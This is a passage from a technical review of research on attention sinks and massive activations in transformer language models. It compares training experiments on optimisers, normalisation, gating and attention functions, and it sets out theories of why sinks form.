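In the GPT-2 design, softmax-1 and OrthoAdam have nearly separate effects. Softmax-1 removes the sink and reduces the outliers at the first token, while OrthoAdam reduces the outliers at all other tokens. This supports the claim by Kaul and colleagues that sinks and outliers are unrelated. In the Llama2 design, however, OrthoAdam alone has no effect, and the outliers at ordinary tokens disappear only when softmax-1 is also used. The attention mechanism and the outlier dimensions therefore cannot be independent, at least in this design.

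The combination also works at 1.4 billion parameters, where it reduces kurtosis at the first token from 1,656.5 to 3.1 with no loss in perplexity. The largest value at that token still averages 182 over the layers, which would pass the threshold of 100, but with a kurtosis near 3 it is only the extreme end of a bell curve. Storing the weights in 4 bits with a basic method raises this model's perplexity from 13.3 to 13.6, and the ordinary model's from 13.4 to 3,578.

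### Removing normalisation while keeping Adam

In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) kept AdamW and changed the normalisation. Outliers appeared with LayerNorm, with RMSNorm and with a version that has no learned gains, whether the model normalised before or after each block.

They then removed normalisation altogether. Without it, training tends to become unstable, because some heads put all their attention on a single token. Their "Outlier Protected" block prevents this by normalising only queries and keys, and it scales down each block's output so that the residual stream does not grow too fast. At 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size they compared, perplexity is 13.9 with either type of block.

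The new block greatly reduced outliers but did not eliminate them, and kurtosis still rose slowly to about 20 during training. He et al. describe the reduction as up to four orders of magnitude, which can't be right under their own definition. Their kurtosis compares the typical size of each channel over many tokens, so it ranges from 1 to the number of channels. A 10,000-fold reduction would therefore need at least 10,000 channels, and a model of this size has far fewer. Their kurtosis values also can't be compared directly with the figures from Kaul et al.

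They connect outliers with how similar the tokens' vectors are. For a matrix $X$ whose rows $x_\alpha$ are the vectors of different tokens,

$$\sum_j \Big(\sum_\alpha X_{\alpha j}^2\Big)^2 + \sum_{j\neq k}\Big(\sum_\alpha X_{\alpha j}X_{\alpha k}\Big)^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}(x_\alpha\cdot x_\beta)^2$$

If the overall size of the activations is fixed, the first term is proportional to their kurtosis. When the vectors become more alike, the right side grows, so the left side must grow too, and part of the increase can appear as outliers. He and colleagues found that design choices that keep the vectors distinct also reduce outliers. However, a rotation leaves the right side unchanged and only moves weight between the two terms on the left. Similarity between tokens therefore allows outliers in single channels but is not enough to produce them.

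The optimiser is again a possible cause of the outliers. He et al. also trained with SOAP, an optimiser that does not scale each weight independently. With SOAP and their new block, 8-bit storage raised the perplexity of a 125-million-parameter model from 14.71 to 14.87. With Adam and pre-norm, it raised perplexity from 16.00 to 63.4. This comparison changes both the optimiser and the block, so it does not show how much each contributes.

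### A trillion tokens without the usual outliers

Experiments with a few billion training tokens don't show whether outliers would return in a longer run. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. They replaced Adam with Muon, an optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a whole. Like Kaul and colleagues, they used an RMSNorm with a single gain. They also added a learned matrix after the token vectors to spread out any large values that start there.

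Park and colleagues' model had an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for a standard model trained with Adam. When they stored both models in 4 bits, theirs averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks and the standard model averaged 26.5. Their recipe made training about 2% slower.

Switching from Adam to Muon reduces outliers but does not eliminate them. In shorter runs of 100 billion tokens, listed in the code repository for *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training*, this change alone lowered excess kurtosis by 80%, from 1,818.56 to 361.35. However, when quantised to 4 bits, the Muon model scored no better than the Adam model unless its vectors were first rotated. Su and colleagues also conclude that Muon alone is not enough.

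Park and colleagues call their model the first at production scale without such outliers. That claim depends on how outliers are defined, since OLMo-2-7B is larger and has no massive activations under the standard test. Their result is still the best evidence that a long training run need not produce outliers, but it comes from one recipe with three changes and concerns the size of activations rather than attention sinks.

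### An outlier that came back

Other experiments aim at the residual stream itself. The stream has two jobs: blocks use it as working memory, and the model reads its final prediction from it. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested whether massive activations are a makeshift solution to this conflict. His "Ledger" models have a scratch stream $D$, which blocks can write to and erase, and a protected stream $C$, from which the model makes its prediction. After each block, the model adds some of the scratch stream to the protected one:

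$$C \leftarrow C + c\,P(D)$$

Here $c$ is a learned gate between 0 and 1, and $P$ is a learned matrix. If the conflict caused the outliers, the protected stream should have none.

Vemula measured two properties of the most prominent channel. Size is its average magnitude divided by that of the median channel. Concentration is its magnitude at the first token divided by its average over all tokens. These are the results with 290 million parameters:

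| Model and stream | Channel | Size | Concentration on first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 828 | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard with normalised queries and keys | 550 | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Ledger, scratch stream | 22 | 17.8 | 2.63 |
| Ledger, protected stream | 22 | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Ledger, protected stream, six times the penalty on adding to it | 22 | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The outlier also appears in the protected stream, where it is smaller than in the standard model but more concentrated on the first token. A stronger penalty on adding to that stream concentrated the outlier even more. A run with 160 million parameters gave a similar result. Vemula concludes that the model rebuilds the outlier wherever it reads its prediction from, so the outlier probably has a function.

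A simpler explanation is that the outlier was copied. The protected stream consists entirely of additions from the scratch stream, and $P$ starts training as the identity matrix. A large value in channel 22 of the scratch stream will therefore appear in channel 22 of the protected stream unless the model learns to filter it out. The scratch stream also still feeds normalised inputs to every block, the arrangement that Sun, Canziani and colleagues identified as the main support for massive activations.

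The standard model is also an unusual baseline. Its concentration of 1.01 means that channel 828 is about as large at the first token as elsewhere, so it is an outlier dimension rather than a massive activation. The Ledger model therefore developed a stronger preference for the first token than the standard model ever showed, rather than recovering one the standard model already had.

Vemula trained one seed per configuration. The 290-million-parameter models have a perplexity of about 56, compared with 41 for the smaller ones, which suggests that the larger models were far from fully trained. Simply normalising queries and keys shrank the outlier about as much as the second stream did, and left the outlier much weaker at the first token than elsewhere.

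## Training experiments on the attention mechanism

In the seven-billion-parameter training runs by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the attention sink persisted through every change to the optimiser, the normalisation and the feed-forward block. Changing attention itself can nearly eliminate the sink, either by no longer requiring attention weights to sum to one or by adding a gate that lets each head switch off its own output. Other changes to attention only move the sink to a different token or to a learned parameter outside the text.

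### One small model, many variations

Gu and colleagues tested the widest range of variations by repeatedly training a small model with Llama's design. It has 10 layers of 8 heads and about 60 million parameters, not counting the token vectors. Training lasted 20,000 steps of a million tokens each on five billion tokens of text, so the model saw each text about four times. Its sink ratio is 18.18%, or about 15 of its 80 heads. Each head accounts for 1.25 percentage points, so smaller differences between runs mean little.

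The sink appears between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then strengthens. A lower learning rate delays and weakens it, even when the model trains for longer to compensate. Batch size makes no difference. The sink disappears when the model trains on far less text for the same number of steps. Gu and colleagues checked for overfitting and concluded that it was not the reason.

Weight decay has a large but irregular effect:

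| Weight decay | Sink ratio | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.20% | 3.72 |
| 0.01 | 15.23% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 (default) | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 41.08% | 3.80 |
| 1 | 37.71% | 3.90 |
| 2 | 6.13% | 4.23 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 5.24 |

Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 more than doubles the sink ratio but makes predictions slightly worse, which is another reason to doubt that the ratio indicates how well optimisation is working. At the highest settings, the model learns poorly and hardly any heads have a sink.

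### Moving the sink to another token

The training data partly determines which token becomes the sink. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training sequence with a random one, the share of heads with a sink at the first token rose to 27.03%. When they randomised the first two tokens, the sink moved to the second token, where 14.08% of heads had a sink, compared with 1.98% at the first. Randomising only the second token left the sink on the first.

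In another experiment, the same token was put in the second or third position of every sequence, and the sink formed on that token. This helps clarify the dispute over whether sinks follow position or the beginning-of-sequence marker. A token can become the sink because it appears in the same place in every sequence, even if it isn't first, so models trained with and without a marker could easily end up with different sink tokens.

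Attention sinks can form without position encodings. Gu and colleagues trained five models with different encodings and one with none, and all six had sinks. The sink ratios ranged from 18.18% to 35.53%, with 20.35% for the model without an encoding. The causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, is therefore enough to distinguish the first token.

A model with learned position vectors may still rely on them to form a sink. In GPT2-XL, Gu and colleagues swapped the position vectors of the first and fifth tokens in a text that repeats a single token. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 62.28% to 1.44%, and 57.63% of heads now had one on the fifth.

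In another run, the first five tokens could all attend to one another, and the model did not have to predict them. One of the five, not always the first, became the sink and had a massive activation.

Gu and colleagues also trained models in which each token can attend only to a window of recent tokens. The sink formed on the first token of the text, and tokens whose window included that token attended to it as a sink. In later windows, which no longer included the first token, the oldest token did not become a sink. When the windows were small, no sink formed.

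Peng and colleagues had said that such a window is why Mistral-7B-v0.3 has almost no sink when the text has no marker. These runs only partly support that explanation. A small window prevents the sink, but when the window is large enough, a sink still forms on an ordinary first token.

### Giving heads somewhere else to put attention

Several teams had already tried to give heads an alternative to attending to the first token. Gu and colleagues report that Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort hypothesised in 2023 that some heads learn to leave the residual stream unchanged, which is hard to do with a softmax. The three researchers proposed two remedies, a gate on the attention output and clipped softmax. Clipped softmax stretches the range of the weights slightly beyond 0 and 1 and then cuts off the excess, so that a weight can be exactly zero.

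The other early remedies add one extra term to the softmax. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and let the extra term have a score $s_{i*}$ and a value vector $v_*$. The head's output is then

$$y_i = \frac{\sum_{j\le i} e^{s_{ij}}\,v_j + e^{s_{i*}}\,v_*}{\sum_{j\le i} e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_{i*}}}$$

Softmax-1, which Evan Miller proposed in 2023 and Kaul and colleagues later tested, sets the extra key's score $s_{i*}$ and value $v_*$ to zero. Xiao and colleagues found that it weakens the sink on the first token, but noted that other early tokens may become sinks instead.

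Sun and colleagues (2024) instead let each head learn an extra key vector $k_*$ and value vector $v_*$, where query $i$ has the attention score $s_{i*} = q_i \cdot k_*/\sqrt{d_h}$ for the extra key. They trained a small GPT-2 this way, and it had no massive activations. Owen and colleagues (2025) retested the method and found that its success depends on the model and that it fails in some cases.

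Gu and colleagues compared several versions of the extra term in their 60-million-parameter model:

| Addition | Heads with a sink on the addition | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Learned token before the text | 74.12% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Learned key and value | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
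| Learned value only | – | 17.53% | 3.73 |

None of these additions removes the need for a sink. Three of them move the sink from the text to the addition itself, and about four times as many heads use it there as used the first token before. A researcher who measured only attention to the first token would wrongly conclude that these models have no sink. The models also depend on the addition and perform much worse if it is removed after training.

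When the value $v_*$ is fixed at zero, attention to the extra term adds nothing to the output, so the sink's only effect is to reduce the weight on real tokens. Gu and colleagues then fixed $v_*$ at non-zero vectors of increasing length. At length 1, 70.03% of heads still had a sink on the extra term. At length 20, 1.51% did, and 25.88% had one on the first token again.

Attention heads avoid sinks that change their output. Consistent with this, the first token's value vectors in LLaMA3-8B are much shorter than those of other tokens.

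In these experiments, massive activations appear at the token that acts as the attention sink. Models with a learned key have none, whether or not the value is also learned, but they return as the norm of a fixed value vector increases and the first token becomes the sink again. In the model with a learned token before the text, that token has the massive activations.

Small design choices can also undo the benefit. For example, when all heads share one learned key and value, the sink tends to return to the first token. Owen and colleagues' mixed results may depend on details like this.

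### Weights that need not sum to one

If heads need a sink because softmax forces them to distribute all their attention, a different way of computing weights should make it unnecessary. Gu and colleagues wrote the attention output in a general form,

$$y_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j\le i} \mathrm{sim}(q_i,k_j)\,v_j$$

where softmax uses $\mathrm{sim}(q_i,k_j)=\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})$ and sets $Z_i$ to the sum of these values. Setting $Z_i=1$ removes the normalisation, so that the weights can all be small at once. They trained models with different choices of both:

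| Similarity function | Normalised | Sink ratio | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (softmax) | Yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| ELU plus one | No | 0.80% | 3.69 |
| ELU plus one, applied to query and key separately | Yes | 53.65% | 4.19 |
| Plain scaled product, which can be negative | No | 0.00% | 3.99 |
| Product after a small network, which can be negative | Yes, with a minimum of 1 | 0.19% | 3.85 |
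| Product after a small network, which can be negative | No | 0.74% | 3.91 |

The sigmoid function squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1. ELU plus one is another function that gives only positive weights.

The two sigmoid models are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in normalisation. Without normalisation, 0.44% of heads have a sink, compared with 30.24% with it. Normalisation alone isn't enough, since hardly any sink forms in the model that uses the product after a small network, where weights can be negative and cancel out. Sinks seem to need weights that are non-negative and sum to one.

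Smaller weights alone do not explain the near-zero ratios. For models without ordinary normalisation, Gu and colleagues rescaled the weights to sum to one before computing the ratio, so a head that put most of a small total weight on the first token would still have counted towards it.

The result also holds at one billion parameters, where the sink ratio is 45.11% with softmax and 2.46% with unnormalised sigmoid attention. The sigmoid model has no massive activations, but its loss is slightly higher, at 3.10 compared with 3.07 for softmax. Gu and colleagues attribute the sink "at least partially" to the dependence between attention weights.

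Changing the attention function after training does not have the same effect. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) put Softpick, a modified softmax whose weights can be zero and need not sum to one, into an already trained one-billion-parameter Qwen model. Without retraining, the average attention on each head's eight most attended tokens fell by only 1.7%.

Another experiment compared two 340-million-parameter models, one trained with softmax and one with Softpick. The same measure fell about 24-fold, from 0.0786 with softmax to 0.0032 with Softpick. The queries and keys explain the difference. In the layers with sinks, the finished Qwen model already gives the first token the highest score for 79% to 94% of queries, whatever function turns scores into weights. The model trained with Softpick does so for fewer than 1%.

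### Gates that let a head output nothing

A gate keeps softmax but multiplies its output by a learned factor. For a token with normalised vector $x_i$ and attention output $y_i$, the gated output is

$$\tilde{y}_i = \sigma(x_i W_g)\odot y_i$$

where $W_g$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate. When the gate is near zero, the head outputs almost nothing wherever its attention goes. It no longer needs a token with a short value vector to achieve this.

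In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared more than 30 variants of gated attention. A gate directly after the attention output worked best. According to Kim and colleagues, this gate reduced the share of attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and made training more stable.

Qiu and colleagues trained a standard transformer and a mixture-of-experts model, each with a gate in its attention mechanism, on 3.5 trillion tokens and report no attention sink in either. Their test is much longer than most others in this area, which makes it less likely that the sink would return with more training. They attribute the absence of a sink to sparsity, because the gate is close to zero for many tokens and depends on the current query.

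Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested which properties of the gate matter in their seven-billion-parameter model. They varied what the gate depends on and whether each channel, each head or only each token gets its own gate value.

| Gate depends on | Separate gate for each | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Current hidden state | Channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
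| | Head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| | Token, shared by all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing (learned constant) | Channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| | Head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| | One value for all heads | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |
| Position | – | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Input vector of the token | – | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

The 46.0% baseline is a share of heads, whereas the 46.7% from the Qwen experiments is a share of attention, so the similarity is a coincidence. But in both experiments, a gate that depends on the hidden state nearly removed the sink. The gate had little effect in the one-million-parameter models that Rizwan and colleagues trained, but those models barely learned their task.

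A constant gate has almost no effect on the sink because it can't change with the input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that an ordinary sink acts as an improvised, input-dependent gate. The result for the shared gate fits this conclusion. That gate can reduce the whole attention block's output for a token, but it can't silence one head while others stay active, so many heads keep their sinks.

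The shared gate also reduces the largest activation about 12-fold, although 31.2% of heads still have a sink. Gates must therefore reduce massive activations partly by some means other than removing the sink. Even a constant gate halves the largest activation. No gate brings it below 100, so the paper is right that the best gates effectively eliminate massive activations only in comparison with the baseline.

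### What remains of the sink under a gate

Kim and colleagues studied the sink in more detail by comparing models with and without a gate. They analysed one-billion-parameter Qwen research models and trained their own pairs of Pythia models. In the Qwen pair, the largest activation is 17,536 without the gate and 378 with it. In Pythia-2.8B, the gate lowers average attention to the first token from 14.7% to 1.1%.

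The gate does not seem to make the model worse. The gated Pythia-410M has a perplexity of 27.99 on Wikipedia text, compared with 29.53 for the ordinary one. The gated model has smaller feed-forward blocks to compensate for the gate's extra parameters.

They then tested whether the gate changes the sink's position. They replaced one token of a text with an end-of-text marker, varying its position, and checked whether the marker received more attention than any other token. In the version without a marker, they checked the first token instead.

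| Token tested | Strongest sink, no gate | Strongest sink, gate | Attention it receives, no gate | Attention it receives, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token, no marker | 58.3% | 17.4% | 13.0% | 1.5% |
| Marker at the start | 93.0% | 70.6% | 20.0% | 3.7% |
| Marker a quarter of the way in | 87.8% | 75.3% | 18.1% | 4.1% |
| Marker halfway | 91.1% | 88.5% | 19.9% | 5.5% |
| Marker three quarters of the way in | 95.3% | 99.0% | 23.7% | 8.6% |

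Kim and colleagues conclude that gating weakens the sink but leaves its location largely unchanged. This holds for the marker, which usually remains the strongest sink, but not for ordinary text, where the first token is the strongest sink in 58.3% of cases without the gate and 17.4% with it.

They explain the weakening by looking at how attention makes tokens resemble each other. Let $A$ be a head's attention matrix, $V$ its value vectors and $Y=AV$ its output. If the value vectors are unrelated to one another and similar in size, the expected covariance between tokens is

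$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{d}\,YY^{\top}\right] = \sigma_V^2 \sum_j a_j a_j^{\top}$$

where $d$ is the length of the value vectors, $\sigma_V^2$ is their variance, and $a_j$ is column $j$ of $A$, which lists how much attention each token gives to token $j$. A sink has an unusually large column, so it contributes a strong pattern shared by many tokens. They call this pattern a spectral spike. The gate multiplies each token's output by factors between 0 and 1, so it can only shrink the sink's contribution or leave it unchanged.

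This is also true of every other pattern in the output, so the mathematics doesn't show that the gate targets sinks. In the Qwen model, patterns closely aligned with sinks keep 4.7% of their raw energy after gating, and weakly aligned ones keep 4.4%. The claim that the gate selectively suppresses sinks therefore depends on standardising each feature across tokens, after which the closely aligned patterns keep 74.0% and the weakly aligned ones keep 94.5%.

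The Softpick model concentrates far less attention on a few tokens than the softmax model does, but the strongest shared pattern in its output is only about 11% weaker, so much of the pattern must come from something other than sinks. Real value vectors are also far from unrelated, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

The gate also affects training. When many tokens attend to the first one, they all contribute to the gradient for its value vector. In Pythia-410M, this gradient becomes 25 times larger than the average for other tokens. With the gate, it is less than six times larger. Kim and colleagues also switched off the gate in the trained Qwen model's gradient calculation while holding the attention weights and incoming gradients fixed. This made the first token's gradient much larger, so the gate directly reduces it.

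### Head size

The size of each head also affects the sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied the length of each head's query and key vectors in two series of experiments. In the first, the model always had 32 heads, so smaller heads reduced its total attention capacity. In the second, they added heads as each head shrank, which kept the combined vector length across heads at 4,096.

| Length of query and key vectors | Sink ratio, 32 heads | Perplexity, 32 heads | Sink ratio, constant total | Perplexity, constant total |
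|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 11.3 | 11.0% | 10.7 |
| 16 | 9.8% | 10.8 | 30.8% | 10.4 |
| 32 | 27.9% | 10.5 | 41.1% | 10.3 |
| 64 | 37.7% | 10.3 | 44.1% | 10.2 |
| 128 (baseline) | 46.0% | 10.1 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 256 | – | – | 52.1% | 10.1 |

They argue that a larger head has more room to separate the sink's key from all other keys, so it can give the sink a much higher score. The second series is the better test because it holds capacity constant, and it shows a smaller effect. At a length of 16, for example, the ratio is 9.8% in the first series, with 32 heads, but 30.8% in the second, so much of the drop in the first series comes from the lost capacity. Gu and colleagues report that the design of the heads does not affect whether a sink emerges. The two findings are compatible, since even the smallest heads have some sinks.

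### Training only on long contexts

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also varied which positions count towards the training loss. Normally every position counts, including early ones with little text before them. Leaving out the early positions trains the model to predict only tokens that have a long context.

| Positions that count | Approximate number | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
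|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 (baseline) | 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 3,072 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 4,096 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 2,048 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 4,096 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Leaving out the early positions also reduces the number of tokens the model learns from, which could weaken the sink by itself. The runs with 4,096 positions avoid this problem, and across them the sink ratio falls from 46.0% to 8.0% and 5.8%, with no loss in perplexity.

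The largest activation instead rises to 42,365, about 11 times the baseline. Very large activations occur here with few sinks, while some of the normalisation experiments produced sinks with only small activations, so neither phenomenon is sufficient for the other.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction. A head can put spare attention on the first token instead of on distant text, and so attend mainly to nearby words. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because the sink disappears in long contexts, where the amount of distant text is greatest.

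In long contexts, heads might instead spread their spare attention over several tokens, none of which reaches the threshold of 0.3. A result from Kim and colleagues makes this plausible. In their Pythia-410M trained on 8,192-token texts, average attention to the first token fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when the test length doubled from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, but the tokens they classified as sinks at each length still received an average of 5.8% each.

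### Released models designed to avoid sinks

Qwen3-Next uses the gate that worked best in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues. However, Kim and colleagues measured only the smaller research models, not Qwen3-Next itself, so their figures show what the gate can do but not what it does in Qwen3-Next.

In GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, the learned term that absorbs spare attention corresponds to a learned score $s_{i*}$ with $v_*$ set to zero. This resembles the learned key that moved the sink off the first token in the 60-million-parameter model. Heads in GPT-OSS could therefore put much of their attention on this term and little on the first token. A fair comparison with LLaMA2-7B would have to count attention to both.

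## Theories of why training produces sinks and large activations

Training experiments show which design changes remove sinks or massive activations, but not what a standard model gains from having them. One explanation for sinks is that an idle head needs a harmless place to put its attention, and another is that a deep network has to limit how much its tokens blend together. These explanations are largely compatible, but those for massive activations conflict more. Massive activations might make the sink token harmless to read from, or they might protect it from excessive gradients during training, and the main experiment on this question is consistent with both views.

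### Heads with nothing to add

The no-op account assumes that a head is useful for only some tokens. For the rest, softmax still makes the head distribute all its attention, so the head puts the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero and adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

This doesn't require extreme scores. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, 999 of them have the same score, and the sink's score is higher by $s$. The sink's weight is

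$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+999} = 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \ln(19 \times 999) \approx 9.85$$

If ordinary value vectors have length 1 and the sink's value vector is zero, the head's output has length at most 0.05. Raising $s$ by another 1.65 reduces this maximum to 0.01.

Spreading attention evenly does not reliably bring a head's output close to zero. Many unrelated value vectors nearly cancel when averaged, but any component they share remains, and near the start of a text there are too few tokens to average over.

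In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) built a toy task to study how such a head forms. Each sequence begins with a start marker, followed by characters. After most characters, the next one is drawn at random, using probabilities estimated from Shakespeare that depend only on the current character. A "t", an "e" or a space is instead followed by a copy of the character before it.

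In a model trained with one attention head and one feed-forward block, the head attends to the preceding character at triggers, where the model has to copy that character, and to the start marker everywhere else. The start marker has the smallest value vector. Switching off the head ruins the copying but doesn't affect the other predictions. The head is therefore idle exactly where it has a sink, as the no-op account predicts.

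The sink keeps growing after the model has nearly mastered the task. Guo and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the feed-forward block already predicts perfectly and the marker's value vector is harmless. Any weight that leaks to other tokens then only adds error. For a large $s$ the leaked weight is proportional to $e^{-s}$ and the extra loss to its square, so

$$\frac{ds}{dt} \propto e^{-2s} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s(t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\ln t$$

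In the derivation, each tenfold increase in training time adds only about 1.15 to the score. In the trained toy model, the score grows roughly logarithmically between steps 1,000 and 10,000, but then grows faster before levelling off near step 100,000. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent in tiny steps, whereas the experiment used Adam.

The theorem also shows that, with attention held fixed, the marker's value vector shrinks when the marker receives most of the attention. Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement because a small value vector attracts attention, and that attention shrinks the value vector further.

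The theorem does not show that a sink has to form, because it also allows equally good solutions with little attention on the marker, in which the marker's value vector cancels the other tokens' contributions. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and note that trained models end up with large scores anyway. The reason may be that exact cancellation depends on another simplification, which is that every text contains each character the same number of times. In real text the counts vary, so a single fixed vector can't cancel the other tokens' contributions in every text.

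Large models have heads like this. In LLaMA2-7B, Guo and colleagues found a head in layer 16 that is active on program code and attends to the first token on Wikipedia text. Setting its output to zero makes predictions much worse on code but hardly affects them on Wikipedia. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma-7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence marker. The marker has the smallest value vector in that head, and the apostrophe has the largest.

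Guo and colleagues also followed checkpoints of an early 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. In layer 24, attention to the first token and the full stop rose rapidly early in training and then stayed above 90%. The value vectors of these tokens were still shrinking between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This supports the claim that attention shrinks the value vector, but the measurements come from one short test sentence.

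Rizwan and colleagues mention an alternative to the view that the sink is empty, in which the model stores information there to use later. Results from Gu and colleagues' small models are evidence against this as a general explanation. When the researchers added an extra key with its value fixed at zero, that value could carry no information, yet most heads used the key as their sink and the loss did not rise.

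### A proof that some tasks need a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a version of the no-op account for a specific task. The input is a start marker followed by tokens with random content, one of which is a trigger. The model must output the average of all tokens so far, excluding the marker, when it reaches the trigger, and exactly zero at every other position.

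The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The model is a single layer with one softmax attention head. It has no feed-forward block, normalisation or residual connection.
- Three coordinates of each vector identify the token as the marker, the trigger or an ordinary token. The marker's content coordinates are zero.
- The other tokens' content coordinates are independent draws from a continuous distribution with bounded density.
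- The error is the worst case over all inputs and positions, not the average.

Under these assumptions, a model with a small enough error must put nearly all its attention on the marker at every non-trigger position, on all but a small fraction of inputs. For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero there is an error level $\eta$ such that

$$\text{error} \le \eta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Pr\left(A_{i,1} \ge 1-\varepsilon \ \text{ for every non-trigger } i\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

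The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the head gives an ordinary token a fixed share of its attention at a position where the output should be zero. The value matrix must then map that token to nearly zero. If this happens for a substantial fraction of inputs, two of these tokens must differ clearly in one content coordinate. At the trigger, the correct averages for those two tokens differ, but the model can no longer distinguish the tokens because both are mapped to nearly zero.

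Ran-Milo also constructs a model with ReLU attention that solves the task perfectly with no attention on the marker. ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero and doesn't make the weights sum to one. As the theory predicts, softmax models trained on sequences of 16 tokens develop strong sinks, while ReLU models develop none. Guo and colleagues likewise found that ReLU attention prevents the sink in their toy task.

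The result for deeper models is much weaker. It guarantees a sink in at least one layer at one non-trigger position, so it does not explain why 92% of heads in LLaMA2-7B have sinks.

The theorem also does not extend to a layer with two heads, which can get arbitrarily close to the right answer without a sink at any non-trigger position. Suppose the heads have opposite value matrices. At non-trigger positions, both heads average the ordinary tokens, so their outputs cancel. At the trigger, one head still averages the tokens while the other attends to the marker and outputs nothing.

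But when Ran-Milo trained a model with two layers and two heads per layer, all four heads developed strong sinks. Training therefore tends to produce sinks even where the task does not require them, which the theorem doesn't explain.

### Keeping tokens distinct

Barbero and colleagues consider the whole network instead of a single head. They argue that real models need to prevent over-mixing, where attention makes tokens too alike, and that sinks do this. Attention replaces part of each token's vector with a weighted average of others, so tokens become more alike as the averaging is repeated. In a simplified transformer without residual connections or non-linear functions, the differences between tokens shrink exponentially with depth.

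They measure mixing by how much a small change to the input vector of token $i$ affects the final vector of token $j$. For a network with $L$ layers, they prove the bound

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^{L} \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar A^{(\ell)}$$

where $C$ limits how much any one layer can amplify a change. Each path is a chain of tokens from $i$ to $j$, and $\bar A^{(\ell)}$ is the attention along its step in layer $\ell$, summed over heads, plus a term for the residual connection when the path stays on the same token. If sinks take 90% of the attention that other tokens used to share, each step between ordinary tokens carries a tenth of its former weight. A path with three such steps carries a thousandth. The bound leaves out how the change affects the attention weights themselves.

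Deeper networks have longer paths, and longer texts have more of them. The account therefore predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts. Barbero and colleagues tested the first prediction on the Llama 3.1 family, counting heads that give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average:

| Model | Layers | Heads | Share of heads above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
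| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.29% |

The trend fits the theory, but width and the number of heads increase along with depth. Gu and colleagues found such a trend in only one of five model families, Pythia. However, their threshold of 0.3 could hide differences, because in some models nearly every head passes it.

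Barbero and colleagues trained models with different context lengths, each with about 120 million parameters, on five billion tokens each. Sinks were almost absent at a context of 128 tokens and became more common as contexts got longer, then levelled off. All the models reached a similar loss.

The seven-billion-parameter runs by Sun, Canziani and colleagues fit this prediction poorly. Sinks were almost as common when only the first 256 positions counted towards the training loss as when 4,096 did. Leaving the early positions out of the loss made sinks much rarer, even though over-mixing should be worst in long contexts. The effect of context length may therefore be specific to small models or short training runs.

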